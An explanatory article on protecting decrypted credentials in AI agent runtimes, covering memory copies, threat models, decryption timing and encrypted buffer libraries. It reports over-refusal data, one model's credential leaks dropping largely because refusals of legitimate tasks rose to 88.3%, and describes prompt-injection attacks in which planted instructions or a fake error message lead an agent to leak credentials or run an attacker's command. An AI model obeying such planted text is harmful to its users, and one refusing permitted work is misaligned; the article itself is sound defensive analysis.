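# Keeping decrypted credentials from leaking out of an AI agent runtime's memory

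## How a decrypted credential ends up in an agent's memory, and who might read it

An AI agent runtime is a program that sends prompts to a language model, runs the tool calls the model generates, and contacts outside services on a user's behalf. Most of those services require a login, so the runtime must hold credentials such as passwords, API keys, private keys, and access tokens. Many of these are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy.

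Careful operators keep credentials encrypted on disk, but the runtime must decrypt a token before using it to log in. The token then stays in the program's memory as readable text for a period called the plaintext window. During this window, someone may read the memory. Copies of the token may also end up in places where they last longer, such as swap space, crash dumps, logs and the text sent to the model.

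Password managers and web servers have had this problem for decades, and most known remedies come from them. The problem is harder in an agent runtime because much of its tools' output goes straight back into the next prompt, and because strangers can influence its actions by writing text that it will read.

### How readable data lingers in a program

The operating system gives each running program, or process, its own range of memory addresses and maps them onto physical memory in blocks called pages. The stack holds the short-lived values of running functions. The heap holds data of unpredictable size or lifetime, such as strings, so a decrypted token nearly always ends up there.

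Freeing heap memory does not erase it. According to *Pipe-Cleaner* (2024), a paper on automated bug-finding, most heap managers don't clear freed blocks because skipping that step is faster, so an attacker can sometimes recover access tokens from memory the program has properly freed. To erase a credential, a program has to deliberately overwrite the bytes.

In languages such as Python, JavaScript and Go, the programmer does not choose when memory is freed. A garbage collector periodically reclaims the space used by objects that the program can no longer reach. *Memory Leak Detection Algorithms in the Cloud-based Infrastructure* (2021) explains that the collector does not free anything the program still refers to. A token in a forgotten cache can therefore stay readable until the process exits.

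Ordinary code also copies secrets. Joining, slicing or re-encoding a string usually creates a new string, and a program that calls web services does all three constantly. According to *Keep your memory dump shut* (2024), a study of password managers, each variable assignment also creates a copy, though in some languages assignment copies only a reference.

Memory can reach the disk in two main ways, through swap and through core dumps (also called crash dumps). When physical memory runs short, Linux writes heap and stack pages to swap, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* describes. A core dump is an image of a process's memory, which the system saves to a file for debugging when certain failures make it stop the process. The Linux man-pages' *core(5)* also mentions a debugger command that produces the same file from a running process. Both mechanisms treat a token like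 any other bytes unless the program has marked the memory beforehand.

### One authenticated call, copy by copy

Suppose a user asks an agent which issues are open in a private GitHub repository. The model outputs a request to run an issue-listing tool, and no secret has moved yet. The steps that follow are typical, though the number of copies of the credential depends on the libraries.

1. The token starts out on disk under authenticated encryption, a method that hides data and also detects tampering. UT Austin's *Protecting secrets*, a set of lecture slides, writes the operation as *ciphertext, tag = Encrypt(key, nonce, plaintext, associated data)*. The nonce is a value that must never repeat under one key. The associated data is visible information that must not change, such as the credential's name. Decryption checks the tag first and releases no plaintext if the check fails. Whoever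 steals this file without the key gets nothing.

2. The runtime obtains the plaintext. OpenClaw, an agent runtime that people can reach through chat services such as Discord and Telegram, can start a helper program for this, for example the command-line tool of the password manager 1Password. The helper holds the token in its own memory (copy 1) and prints it to its output. The runtime receives that output in a buffer (copy 2) and keeps the value as a string (copy 3). As OpenClaw's *Secrets management* explains, this happens at startup and on reload, and every request then reads from the resulting in-memory snapshot. Copy 3 therefore normally lives as long as the runtime does.

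3. To log in, the runtime builds an HTTP header, a line of text at the top of the request, by joining the words "Authorization: Bearer" to the token. That makes a new string (copy 4). The HTTP library then writes all the headers into a buffer for sending (copy 5).

4. The connection uses TLS, the encryption behind https addresses. An eavesdropper on the network sees only ciphertext. The buffer with the readable request is still in the runtime's memory, however, and stays there until something overwrites it. GitHub decrypts the request at its end and has its own copy, which the runtime cannot control.

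5. The response comes back, normally a list of issues with no token in it. There are exceptions. A login exchange returns fresh tokens by design, and some debugging services return the request's own headers to the caller. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, used three such echo services as probes when they tested a credential vault. In cases like these the response holds copy 6.

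6. The runtime captures whatever the tool printed. Usually that is the list of issues. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, found an add-on for Google Workspace whose debugging line printed its access token and its refresh token, which puts copy 7 in the tool output.

7. The runtime adds the tool output to the model context, meaning all the text that it sends to the model on a turn. If a token was in the output, it is now in the conversation held in memory (copy 8), in the stored trace of the session (copy 9) and at the model provider (copy 10). Later turns usually send the conversation again.

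Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps session transcripts in plaintext on the user's disk for 30 days by default. Anthropic's own standard retention period for commercial customers is also 30 days, according to its *Data usage* page. TLS protects the text in transit but not the copies stored at either end.

The first five copies are made during normal operation. Some are necessary, since a program must have a bearer token in readable form somewhere to send it, and the remedy is to make these copies few and short-lived. One approach keeps the token encrypted in memory until a request needs it. The other five copies are mostly accidental, and good code can avoid them altogether.

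Many programs expect a credential in an environment variable, a named value that a process receives when it starts. Docker, whose software packages programs into containers, warns that these values are held in memory and appear in process listings and in the output of its inspection command. OpenClaw resolves credentials into environment variables for some of the tool servers it launches, so each of those child processes starts with a copy. For SSH logins to a remote sandbox, it writes the decrypted key to a temporary file with restrictive permissions, so a readable key can be on the same disk as a configuration file that contains no secrets.

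Suppose a runtime holds 50 credentials and makes 600 authenticated calls an hour. It makes one call every six seconds, and if the calls are evenly spread across the credentials, it uses each one once every five minutes. If the runtime decrypts credentials at startup, all 50 are readable in memory the whole time it runs, although at a typical moment it needs one or none. Each call also copies a credential into a header string and a request buffer, which adds 1,200 copies an hour, or 28,800 a day. The program will overwrite most of them as it reuses the memory, but nobody can predict which ones will survive or for how long.

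### What an agent adds to an old problem

An ordinary server runs a fixed program, so its developers can list the functions that touch a credential and check each one. Its logs may leak the credential, but its output goes to a client and does not return to the server as instructions.

Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI, which has its own credential vault, compare conventional applications with agents by where copies of a secret can end up. A conventional application confines a secret to a secrets manager and a few trusted processes. An agent adds a persistent conversation, documents fetched from outside, tool descriptions, execution traces, messages between agents, and output that users see. Designers built most of these to retain and retrieve text, which makes them unsuitable for secrets.

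Kenney and colleagues describe exposure as a chain of five stages. First, a secret enters through a message, a source file or a tool's configuration. Second, it spreads into the context, logs, memory stores and error messages. Third, an attacker's instruction or a mistake by the model triggers its disclosure or misuse. Fourth, the service accepts the token and carries out the action. Fifth, a long-lived token keeps working outside the original session. They argue that good design can remove the first two stages entirely, because a reusable credential that never enters the model's context or the agent's own process cannot spread from there. One such design gives the agent only a placeholder string, which a separate credential broker replaces with the real token in outgoing requests. The decrypted token is then in the broker's memory, which needs the same care. The fourth stage also remains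 possible, since an agent without the secret can still request an authorized but destructive action.

### Four kinds of attacker

The scavenger is an attacker who never touches the running program and only reads what it left behind on disks, in backups or in published files. Anthropic's *claude directory* page warns that if a command prints a credential, Claude Code writes the value to the session transcript, where file permissions are the only protection. A heap snapshot, a debugging file that users can create on demand, contains the whole conversation and any credentials the process held, and Claude Code's automatic cleanup does not delete it. Sometimes the scavenger doesn't even need access to the machine. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes a scan of about 46,500 public software packages that found 33 Claude Code settings files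 containing live credentials.

A memory reader is an attacker who can use a flaw to read part of a live process's memory but cannot run code there. In May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed such a flaw in Ollama, a widely used program for running language models locally. Ollama is a model server, not an agent runtime, but its memory holds similar data. An outsider with no password could make the server read past the end of a buffer and send out the result. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) lists user prompts, system prompts and environment variables holding API keys among the data at risk, along with tool outputs when a coding agent routes its traffic through Ollama. Cyera counted roughly 300,000 servers exposed to the internet and says they are exposed by default. According to the vulnerability record at GCVE (2026), however, a default installation accepts only local connections, and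 many operators change the setting. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw. Memory readers get whatever a leak happens to contain, which may be 50 tokens or none, so keeping fewer copies of a credential, and for less time, helps against them.

The code runner executes programs either inside the runtime's process or in a separate process under the same user account. Even a separate process can often read the runtime's memory. Under the classic Linux rules, a program can attach to another program run by the same user and read its memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page gives the example of a compromised chat client extracting credentials from a browser or an SSH session. Yama is an optional kernel module that can restrict this access. Encrypting credentials in memory gives only weak protection against code inside the runtime's own process. hardware-enclave's *Threat Model*, written for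 a Rust library that protects keys with security chips, notes that such an attacker can read the plaintext right after decryption or call the decryption function. This kind of attack is more likely in an agent than in most programs, because agents are expected to install other people's code. Many skills, the add-on modules that Chen and colleagues studied, run with the full privileges of their host program.

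A prompt injector has no access to the machine, but plants instructions in a web page, an email or a code repository and waits for an agent to read them. Chen and colleagues ran 3,156 skills in a sandbox with fake credentials. They found 237 that behaved normally in ordinary use but exposed a credential in at least one of three attempts when the material they processed contained a planted instruction. Better models have not removed the problem. In *CredLeakBench* (2026), which tests whether agents give credentials to the wrong recipient, every model leaked. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 31.2% of cases in the directed setting and 1.8% when it acted autonomously, but much of that drop came from refusing legitimate tasks, which rose from 6.6% to 88.3%.

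A prompt injector can also become a code runner. UT Austin's slides describe a June 2026 demonstration in which the security group 0DIN asked Claude Code to set up a freshly copied project. The setup failed with an ordinary-looking error message that gave a command to fix it. The agent ran the command, which fetched further instructions from an attacker-controlled server and gave the attacker a shell under the developer's account. With that shell, the attacker could use any same-user route.

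The table sets the main leak routes against the four attackers. "Partly" means that the attacker gets whichever bytes the flaw happens to expose.

| Where the copy lies | Scavenger | Memory reader | Code runner | Prompt injector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, crash dumps, heap snapshots | Yes | No | Dumps and snapshots yes; swap usually needs administrator rights | Only if the agent can read the file |
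| Transcripts, logs, settings files | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the agent can read the file |
| Live heap, including freed blocks | No | Partly | Yes | Only by getting code to run |
| Environment variables | Only if a dump or log recorded them | Partly | Yes | Yes, if the agent can run shell commands |
| Model context | Through the stored transcript | Partly | Yes | Yes, by inducing the agent to repeat or send it |

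## Choosing when to decrypt: at startup, for each request, or with a short cache

The runtime with 50 credentials rarely needs more than one at a time, so instead of decrypting them all at startup, it can use just-in-time decryption, where it decrypts a credential only when a request needs it and wipes the plaintext afterwards. As a compromise, the runtime can decrypt a credential on first use, cache the plaintext for some seconds or minutes in case another request needs it, and then discard it.

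The choice of when to decrypt affects how long credentials stay in memory as plaintext, how long requests wait, what happens when the secret store (the vault or password manager that supplies the credentials) is down, and how soon the runtime picks up a new credential after rotation (routine replacement).

### Decrypting at startup

OpenClaw decrypts credentials at startup and keeps them in an in-memory snapshot, so sending a Discord reply or a Telegram message does not trigger a new lookup. OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model* gives reliability as the reason. If the vault goes down, an agent that is already running can keep working.

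Decrypting at startup also makes each request fastest, since the value is already in memory. The slow part happens once, and OpenClaw can get many credentials from a helper program in one batch.

An outage during startup is harder to handle. As of May 2026, one unresolvable reference on any enabled feature aborted OpenClaw's whole startup, so a missing Telegram token could stop an agent that had 49 other working credentials. A reload either succeeded completely or left the old snapshot in place. In the newer design, if a lookup fails but a retry might fix it, OpenClaw can usually start anyway and mark only the affected model provider or chat account as unavailable. If this happens during a reload, the affected component keeps its previous value, marked as stale, as long as its reference and other settings are unchanged. A failure in the credentials that guard OpenClaw's own gateway, the central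 process that accepts connections, still blocks startup.

According to OpenClaw's *Secrets*, requests to an unavailable component fail with a specific error and never fall back to a different credential. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32970* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how earlier versions of OpenClaw treated a configured but unavailable local login credential as unset and could then use the credentials meant for a remote gateway.

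### When rotation does not reach the copy in memory

The main weakness of a startup snapshot is credential rotation. If an operator replaces a token in 1Password, a running OpenClaw keeps using the old one until it is reloaded or restarted. By contrast, a change in OpenClaw's own shared store triggers an automatic refresh. If that refresh fails, OpenClaw keeps the saved value and the operator has to repeat the reload.

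A stale credential is mostly a nuisance when the runtime sends it to another service. The service rejects the old token, and the operator sees failed logins. The runtime can respond to the rejection by fetching the new value and retrying once. Staleness is more dangerous when outsiders present the credential to the runtime, because the runtime keeps accepting a secret that its owner has withdrawn, and no error reveals the problem.

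OSV's *CVE-2026-45005* (2026) describes a caching flaw in OpenClaw's webhooks, which are web addresses that outside services call to start a task. Versions before 2026.4.23 cached the secrets that protected webhook routes and did not clear that cache on reload, so old secrets stayed valid even after an operator rotated them and reloaded. An attacker who had once held a valid secret could keep starting the configured tasks until someone restarted the gateway or the plugin. The flaw has a severity score of 5.9 out of 10.

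OSV's *CVE-2026-43585* (2026) describes a related flaw with a severity score of 9.2. OpenClaw before version 2026.4.15 captured its settings for checking bearer tokens at startup, and the code that handled incoming connections did not look them up again for each request. The gateway therefore still accepted old tokens after they were rotated. People often rotate a token because it has leaked, and a bug like this makes that standard response ineffective.

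### Decrypting for each request

IronClaw, a personal assistant written in Rust, decrypts credentials for each request. Its tools run as WebAssembly, a compiled format that a host program can confine, and they never receive a credential. When a tool asks for a web request, the host decrypts the credential only after checking that the destination is on an allowlist and that the tool may use the credential. It then inserts the credential, sends the request, and scans the response for secrets before passing it to the tool. OneCLI, a gateway that adds credentials to agents' outgoing requests, also decrypts them only at request time.

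IronClaw keeps its credentials in a database under AES-256-GCM, a standard form of authenticated encryption. IronClaw derives a separate key for each credential:

*derived key = HKDF-SHA256(master key, salt)*

HKDF derives keys from other keys, and the salt is a random 32-byte value stored next to the ciphertext in the database. The master key comes from an environment variable or the operating system's keychain. In version 0.4.0, IronClaw holds the decrypted value in its own data type and overwrites the value with zeros as soon as the program has finished with it. Copying the value creates a second plaintext, which lasts until the program has finished with the copy.

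Speed is rarely a good argument against this design. Decrypting a short token takes microseconds, so nearly all the delay comes from fetching the ciphertext. If each fetch took 20 milliseconds, the example runtime's 600 calls an hour would add 12 seconds of waiting, far less than the time the language model takes.

Availability is a better argument for decrypting at startup. Fetching for every request means 14,400 lookups a day, and each one can fail. A ten-minute outage of the store would break about 100 calls, while a startup snapshot would lose none. But fetching and decrypting do not have to happen together. A runtime can load the ciphertext into memory at startup, keep it encrypted, and decrypt it locally for each request. It then handles an outage about as well as OpenClaw does, but holds the plaintext for far less time. The ciphertext can go stale too, so the runtime still has to refresh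 it after rotation.

If the runtime reads the credential from the store for each request, the first request after a rotation gets the new value. The runtime can also enforce rules at each read. IronClaw refuses to return an expired secret, and it records when it last used each credential and how often, which helps an operator find credentials that nobody needs. If a username and password are stored as separate entries, a rotation between the two reads can produce a mismatched pair. marimo, a maker of programming notebooks, advises users to put fields that rotate together into one secret.

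Some systems decrypt once for a larger unit of work. CrewAI, a platform for running AI agents, looks up secrets when an automation starts, so a rotated value reaches the next run without a new deployment, according to its *AWS Workload Identity (OIDC Federation)*. AWS offers coding agents a wrapper that looks up a secret for a single command. According to AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents*, the value exists only in the wrapper's memory and in the arguments of the command it starts. The plaintext then lasts as long as the command runs, which may be half a second for a web request. However, one of the examples passes a database password to a Docker container as an environment variable, where it can remain for the life of the container.

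### How many credentials are readable at once

The average number of readable credentials is the call rate multiplied by the holding time:

*L = λ × W*

Here *λ* is the number of calls per second and *W* is the number of seconds each call keeps its credential readable. The formula is Little's law, from queueing theory. The example runtime makes 600 calls an hour, so *λ* is 1/6.

- If the runtime holds each credential for 5 milliseconds, *L* = 1/6 × 0.005, or about 0.0008.
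- If the HTTP client keeps the header for the whole of a 500-millisecond request, *L* = 1/6 × 0.5, or about 0.08.
- With decryption at startup, all 50 credentials are readable at every moment.

The 5-millisecond figure is hard to reach in practice because the runtime would have to erase the token as soon as it had sent the request, and many HTTP clients keep the headers until the response arrives. The 0.08 figure is therefore more realistic, and it is still about 600 times lower than 50.

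These averages are also roughly the odds that a single read of memory at a random moment will catch a credential in use, about 0.08% in the 5-millisecond case and 8% in the 500-millisecond case. An attacker who could read the entire heap at 1,000 random moments would have about a 57% chance of catching at least one credential, even with the 5-millisecond window. Crash dumps will contain credentials more often than the averages suggest, because a program is more likely to fail while it is handling a request, which is when a credential is readable.

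The calculation counts only the time the runtime deliberately holds the plaintext, but header strings and request buffers from each call can remain in memory afterward. If these copies last a minute on average before other data overwrites them, *L* is 1/6 × 60, or 10 credentials, and it hardly matters whether the runtime holds each plaintext for 5 or 500 milliseconds. Just-in-time decryption can even make this worse, because every call creates a new plaintext that may not be wiped, whereas a snapshot reuses a single one. Much of the theoretical gain from just-in-time decryption disappears in languages where the program cannot reliably erase strings.

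It also leaves out the wrapping key, which encrypts the stored credentials. In IronClaw this is the master key, which stays in memory for as long as the encryption component exists. An attacker who obtains both the key and the database can decrypt everything, however briefly each credential was readable. Decrypting credentials only briefly still helps against a scavenger who finds a crash dump. A dump from a runtime that decrypts at startup gives the scavenger 50 working credentials immediately, while a dump from IronClaw is not enough without the ciphertext. But a code runner inside the process can still call the decryption function.

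How much the program decrypts at once also matters. svault-ai, a program that gives AI agents controlled access to secrets, builds a temporary map of decrypted secrets whenever it reads a vault and, according to its *Security model*, frees the map without wiping the individual entries. If all 50 credentials were in one vault, a request for one could leave traces of the other 49. IronClaw avoids this by encrypting each credential separately. svault-ai's background process does wipe its keys after a period of inactivity, which limits how long they are exposed, but this suits a developer's laptop better than an agent that works through the night.

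### What a short cache buys

AWS offers a helper program, the Workload Credentials Provider, that caches secrets in memory for 300 seconds by default. It cannot discard an entry early, so AWS warns that it may return an old value if a secret rotates before the entry expires.

That default would do little for the example runtime, which uses each credential once every 300 seconds. If the calls were perfectly regular, each entry would expire just as the next request for it arrived, so the cache would save almost no lookups while holding all 50 credentials almost all the time. If the calls came at random at the same average rate, the cache would save half the lookups and hold 25 unexpired credentials on average.

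Even the lower number depends on the cache erasing entries when they expire. AWS describes refreshing a secret when someone requests it after its cache lifetime ends. If a cache does only this and has no timer to wipe old entries, the stale plaintext stays in memory until the next request. A shorter lifetime would then pick up rotated credentials sooner without reducing how long plaintext stays in memory.

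Caches are more useful when calls come in bursts, as they often do when an agent works on one task. If the agent calls GitHub every three seconds for a minute, a ten-second cache reduces the number of lookups from 20 to five. But the GitHub token is then readable for about 50 seconds of that minute, compared with ten seconds if the runtime decrypted it separately for each 500-millisecond request. If the ciphertext is already in memory, lookups take so little work that a cache hardly helps. marimo sets its default cache lifetime to zero and recommends a positive value only where stale credentials are acceptable.

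Some systems combine a cache with loading at startup. In May 2026, AWS added pre-fetching to its Secrets Manager Agent (a helper program, not an AI agent), which can now load a chosen list of secrets into its cache when it starts (AWS, 2026). Applications start faster, but the listed secrets are in memory before any application requests them.

The table compares the three choices for the example runtime, assuming a ten-second cache that wipes entries on expiry.

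| | At startup | For each request | Ten-second cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average readable credentials | 50 | 0.0008 to 0.08 | About 1.7 |
| Delay for a request | None | A fetch and a decryption, or only a decryption if the ciphertext is local | The same, but only on first use |
| Secret store goes down | Running agents continue; a restart may fail | Calls fail unless the ciphertext is local | Calls fail once entries expire |
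| New value after rotation | After a reload or restart | On the next fetch | Within ten seconds |

### Handling one request, step by step

A runtime that decrypts just in time needs to follow a fixed order.

1. **Fetch.** Check that the tool may use this credential with this destination, then get the ciphertext from memory or from the store. Set a time limit on the fetch. If it fails, return an error and do not try another credential.

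2. **Verify.** Check the authentication tag before using any of the plaintext. Cryptographic libraries normally do this within the decryption call. One of IronClaw's tests alters the last byte of an encrypted value and confirms that decryption then fails. The check should also cover the credential's name, as associated data. IronClaw's code for version 0.4.0 does not include it. Someone who could write to the database could therefore copy the GitHub token's ciphertext and salt into the entry for a weather service, and the runtime would decrypt the token without complaint and send it to the weather service.

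3. **Decrypt into a protected buffer.** This is a block of memory that the program can reliably overwrite and that the operating system keeps out of swap. An ordinary string is a poor destination, because the program may be unable to erase it.

4. **Use.** Build the header as late as possible and hand it straight to the HTTP client. Do not store the value in an object that outlives the request.

5. **Wipe.** Overwrite the buffer on every path out of the function, including errors and timeouts. Rust can do this automatically when a value goes out of scope. In Python or JavaScript the usual tool is a *finally* block, which runs whether or not the code before it failed.

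When a program times out waiting for a response, the HTTP client may still be working in the background with its own copy of the header. The runtime should cancel the request and wait until the client has released the buffer before wiping it. If the operating system kills the process, none of this cleanup code runs.

### Retries, connection pools and parallel calls

Retries can multiply the holding time. Suppose a request fails twice and succeeds on the third attempt, each attempt takes 500 milliseconds, and the program waits one second and then two seconds between attempts. Holding the credential throughout keeps it readable for 4.5 seconds. Wiping it before each pause and decrypting it again afterwards reduces that to 1.5 seconds. A service that has stopped responding can keep credentials readable for longer. If every call ran to a 30-second timeout with no retries, the example runtime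 would have five credentials readable on average.

Connection pools keep network connections open so that later requests can reuse them. The connection itself may not need the credential, but the client object that manages it often keeps the credential in its default headers for as long as the client exists. OpenClaw's placeholders don't always prevent this, because some providers' libraries do not let OpenClaw insert the real credential at the moment of sending, so it has to hand over the plaintext just before it creates the client. Database libraries often keep the password too, so that they can reconnect after a dropped connection. HTTP/2 header compression can also store recent headers, including the one with the token, for the life of the connection, unless the client marks them as sensitive.

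Parallel calls raise the peak number of plaintext copies in memory even when the average stays low. If an agent starts 20 requests at once and each one decrypts its own copy, there are 20 plaintexts in memory for the next half second. If the requests share one copy instead, the runtime can't wipe it until the last request has finished. When requests to GitHub start every 400 milliseconds and take 500, one is always in progress, so the shared copy is never wiped. Setting a maximum age for the copy solves this. After a few seconds, the runtime decrypts a new copy for new requests and wipes the old one once the requests using it have finished.

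Limiting the number of calls also helps. IronClaw allows a tool at most 50 web requests per execution. If each request took 500 milliseconds and they ran one after another, a tool that used all 50 with the same credential would keep it readable for 25 seconds in total. Without a limit, a tool stuck in a loop or controlled by a prompt injector could keep the credential readable almost continuously.

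## Storing secrets in an encrypted buffer pool

A runtime that keeps ciphertext in memory and decrypts it for each request has to protect both the plaintext while a request is using it and the wrapping key, which must be available whenever a request arrives. Some libraries provide special buffers for both.

memguard (2024) does this for programs written in Go. hardware-enclave, written in Rust, has a more compact design from 2026 that fits up to 126 short secrets into one page of memory. Both libraries encrypt secrets between uses and split the wrapping key into two values. Their code is public, and in several places it offers less protection than the documentation suggests.

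### A guarded buffer for a single secret

memguard requests memory directly from the operating system, so Go's garbage collector never moves or copies the contents. Each buffer takes up at least three pages, usually of 4,096 bytes each. The middle page holds the secret and is a locked page, meaning that memguard has told the operating system not to write it to swap. On either side is a guard page, which the program may neither read nor write. If a bug makes the program run past the end of the buffer into a guard page, the program crashes instead of leaking or overwriting the data beyond.

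A 32-byte secret fills less than 1% of its page, and memguard puts it at the very end, against the rear guard page, so that reading even one byte too far causes a crash. If the secret were at the start, a faulty read could cover another 4,064 bytes before reaching the guard page. Open Sesame's *Memory Protection*, which documents similar buffers in a Linux secrets manager, describes a test that starts a separate process to read one byte past the secret and passes only if the operating system kills that process.

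A read or write that lands just before the secret is harder to catch, because it hits the unused part of the same page, where no guard page stops it. memguard therefore fills those 4,064 bytes with random values, known as canary bytes, and puts a copy in each guard page. When the program destroys the buffer, memguard compares the copies, and a mismatch means something wrote outside its own area. This check detects a bad write only after it has happened, and it can't detect a bad read.

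memguard can also make the middle page read-only. It does this by default for decrypted secrets, so any attempt to change one crashes the program. This prevents corruption but not disclosure, since the program can still read the page.

### Why memguard added encryption

Keeping the example runtime's 50 credentials in guarded buffers would take 150 pages, or 600 KiB. memguard would lock 50 of them, or 200 KiB, to protect a few kilobytes of tokens. That is little memory for a modern computer, but operating systems limit how much a process may lock. *encrypting secrets in memory*, a 2019 post by memguard's developer, gives this limit and the three-page minimum per buffer as the reasons for adding encryption. Ciphertext can sit in ordinary memory and does little harm if it reaches swap. The program then needs to guard only one long-lived secret, the wrapping key.

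memsafe, a Rust library, makes each secret's page inaccessible between uses. Reading a secret takes about 1.1 microseconds, compared with 0.35 nanoseconds from the ordinary heap, which hardly matters for a runtime that makes one call every six seconds. But each secret still needs its own locked page, and the page still contains plaintext, so a copy of physical memory would reveal it.

memguard's encrypted design has three kinds of object. An Enclave is a sealed secret, which means that it contains only authenticated ciphertext. A LockedBuffer is a guarded buffer for plaintext. The Coffer stores the wrapping key. To open an Enclave, memguard goes through these steps:

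1. It allocates a guarded buffer of the right size for the plaintext.
2. It rebuilds the wrapping key in another guarded buffer.
3. It decrypts the ciphertext into the first buffer and checks the authentication tag. The cipher is XSalsa20-Poly1305, a form of authenticated encryption.
4. It destroys its copy of the wrapping key and returns the plaintext buffer, which the program should destroy after use.

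To seal a secret, memguard rebuilds the key, encrypts the data, destroys the key copy and wipes the original plaintext. Enclaves use no locked pages, so their number is limited only by available memory.

In one version of the code, if decryption fails in step 3, for example because a bug has damaged the ciphertext, the function that opens an Enclave returns an error without destroying its copy of the wrapping key. The complete key can then stay in memory until the program exits or purges its secrets.

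A single purge call destroys every open buffer and replaces the wrapping key, which makes all existing Enclaves undecryptable. The example runtime could discard its 50 stored credentials this way without finding and overwriting each one, although copies outside memguard's buffers would remain.

### Splitting the wrapping key

memguard stores the wrapping key as a split key, two values that it must combine to recover the original. The method comes from the textbook *Cryptography Engineering*, and programmers sometimes call it a Boojum.

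The encrypted buffer pool uses two operations, XOR and a cryptographic hash function. XOR, written ⊕, compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. XORing with the same value twice cancels out, so *A ⊕ B ⊕ B = A*. The hash function, written *H*, turns any input into a fixed-length value that looks random, with no practical way to recover the input from it.

Let *K* be the 32-byte wrapping key and *R* be 32 random bytes. The program stores *R* and a second value, *L*:

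*L = K ⊕ H(R)*

To recover the key, it computes:

*L ⊕ H(R) = K ⊕ H(R) ⊕ H(R) = K*

Neither stored value is enough by itself to recover the key. *R* is unrelated to the key, and *L* is the key masked with a hash that nobody can compute without *R*.

The program can also change both values without changing the key, which is called re-keying. It picks a new random value *R′* and replaces *L* with:

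*L′ = L ⊕ H(R) ⊕ H(R′)*

The new pair still gives the same key:

*L′ ⊕ H(R′) = L ⊕ H(R) ⊕ H(R′) ⊕ H(R′) = L ⊕ H(R) = K*

The same argument applies to every later round, so the program can re-key any number of times without having to re-encrypt a credential.

Here is an example with one byte instead of 32. The key is 01101011, and the hash values are invented.

| | *R* | *H(R)* | *L* | *L ⊕ H(R)* |
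|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 00101100 | 11010001 | 10111010 | 01101011 |
| After re-keying | 10111001 | 01001110 | 00100101 | 01101011 |

If an attacker reads *L* before the change and *R* after it, combining them gives 10111010 ⊕ 01001110 = 11110100, which is not the key. To recover the key, the attacker has to read both values between one change and the next.

The order of operations also matters, because computing *L ⊕ H(R)* first would briefly recreate the key. memguard instead combines the two hashes first, which gives 10011111 in the example, and then XORs the result into *L*.

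### How often the halves change

In 2019 memguard changed both values, which total 512 bits, every 8 milliseconds. Later code changes them every 500 milliseconds. An attacker who wants a matching pair must therefore read at least 64,000 bits per second at the old interval, but only 1,024 at the new one. In exchange, the program does less background work, rewriting the 64 bytes twice a second instead of 125 times.

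According to the 2019 post, the Coffer takes up six pages of memory, three for each half. The later code adds a third buffer for generating random bytes, which brings the total to nine pages.

The later code also has a flaw that weakens the protection against slow reads. After each change, it wipes the hash of the new *R* but leaves the hash of the old *R* in ordinary memory until something overwrites it. XORing that hash with the old *L* gives the key, so an attacker who has copied *L* could find the matching hash later in the program's discarded data instead of having to read both halves within the same half-second.

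If memguard ever fails to get random bytes for re-keying, it prints a blank line and stops re-keying permanently. Everything else keeps working, so an operator would probably not notice. memguard's future goals include evaluating and improving the Coffer.

### One locked page, divided into slots

*hardware-enclave 0.1.0* (Gowdy, 2026) describes its memory protection as a port of code from Asherah, GoDaddy's encryption library. Asherah mostly handles 32-byte encryption keys, and the port keeps 32 bytes as its default size.

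The hardware-enclave library locks a single page and divides it into 32-byte slots, instead of giving each secret its own pages. A 4,096-byte page has 128 slots. Slots 0 and 1 permanently hold the two halves of the wrapping key, and the library allocates the other 126 as needed. Macs with Apple chips use 16 KiB pages, which have room for 512 slots. A set of reusable slots like this is called a buffer pool.

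At startup the library fills slot 1 with random bytes and generates a wrapping key. It then writes the key XORed with the SHA-256 hash of slot 1 into slot 0, and wipes the original key. Suppose a program then wants to decrypt a 32-byte secret:

1. **Acquire.** The library takes the last slot on its list of free ones, at first slot 127, and marks it as in use. It rebuilds the wrapping key there. Slot 126 can then hold the decrypted secret.
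2. **Use.** The program works with the bytes through a handle, an object that represents the slot. Only one part of the program can hold the handle at a time.
3. **Wipe.** When the handle goes out of scope, the library overwrites the slot with zeros.
4. **Release.** The library wipes the slot once more and puts it back on the free list. The next request will normally get this same slot.

The pool also has a cache. A slot can keep a decrypted secret after use so that the program doesn't have to decrypt it again. When the program requests a cached secret, the library copies it into a free slot and marks the cached entry as recently used.

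If the free list is empty, the library evicts the cached secret that has gone unused the longest. Suppose it cached secrets A, B and C in that order, the program has since read A again, and every other slot is in use. The next request evicts B. The library wipes B's slot before giving it to the new request, and B's ciphertext stays in ordinary memory in case the program needs it later.

If all 126 slots are in use and the cache is empty, hardware-enclave has nothing to evict, so it waits up to 30 seconds for a free slot and creates a separate guarded buffer if none appears. Rebuilding the wrapping key also needs a slot, but the function that does this fails immediately if none is free. A program that kept 126 handles open therefore could not decrypt anything until it released one. The example runtime handles perhaps 20 requests at once, well below that limit.

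### How the pool compares with its documentation

**The wrapping key is sometimes whole.** The claim in hardware-enclave's threat model that the library never stores the master key whole is true only between uses. At startup, the complete key is briefly in ordinary heap memory that the library has not locked. It is also whole in a slot each time the library encrypts or decrypts something.

Neither half reveals the key alone, but an attacker rarely has to find them separately because they are next to each other in the first 64 bytes of the page. A faulty read that starts in the memory just below the page could pick up both. In memguard, each half has its own guard pages, so no continuous read from outside can reach either half.

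**The pool page has no guard pages.** GoDaddy's description of Asherah shows a guard page on each side of the shared page. hardware-enclave 0.2.6 requests exactly one page, and the allocation function shown by Gowdy (2026), in *hardware-enclave 0.1.2*, adds no guard pages. Nothing separates the slots either, so a read that runs past the end of slot 100 continues into slot 101, which may hold another secret. Rust normally checks for this kind of mistake, but unsafe code and C libraries can bypass the check.

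**The halves do not change while the process runs.** hardware-enclave has no re-keying function, so an attacker can copy slot 0 today and slot 1 next week, and the two will still match if the process has not restarted.

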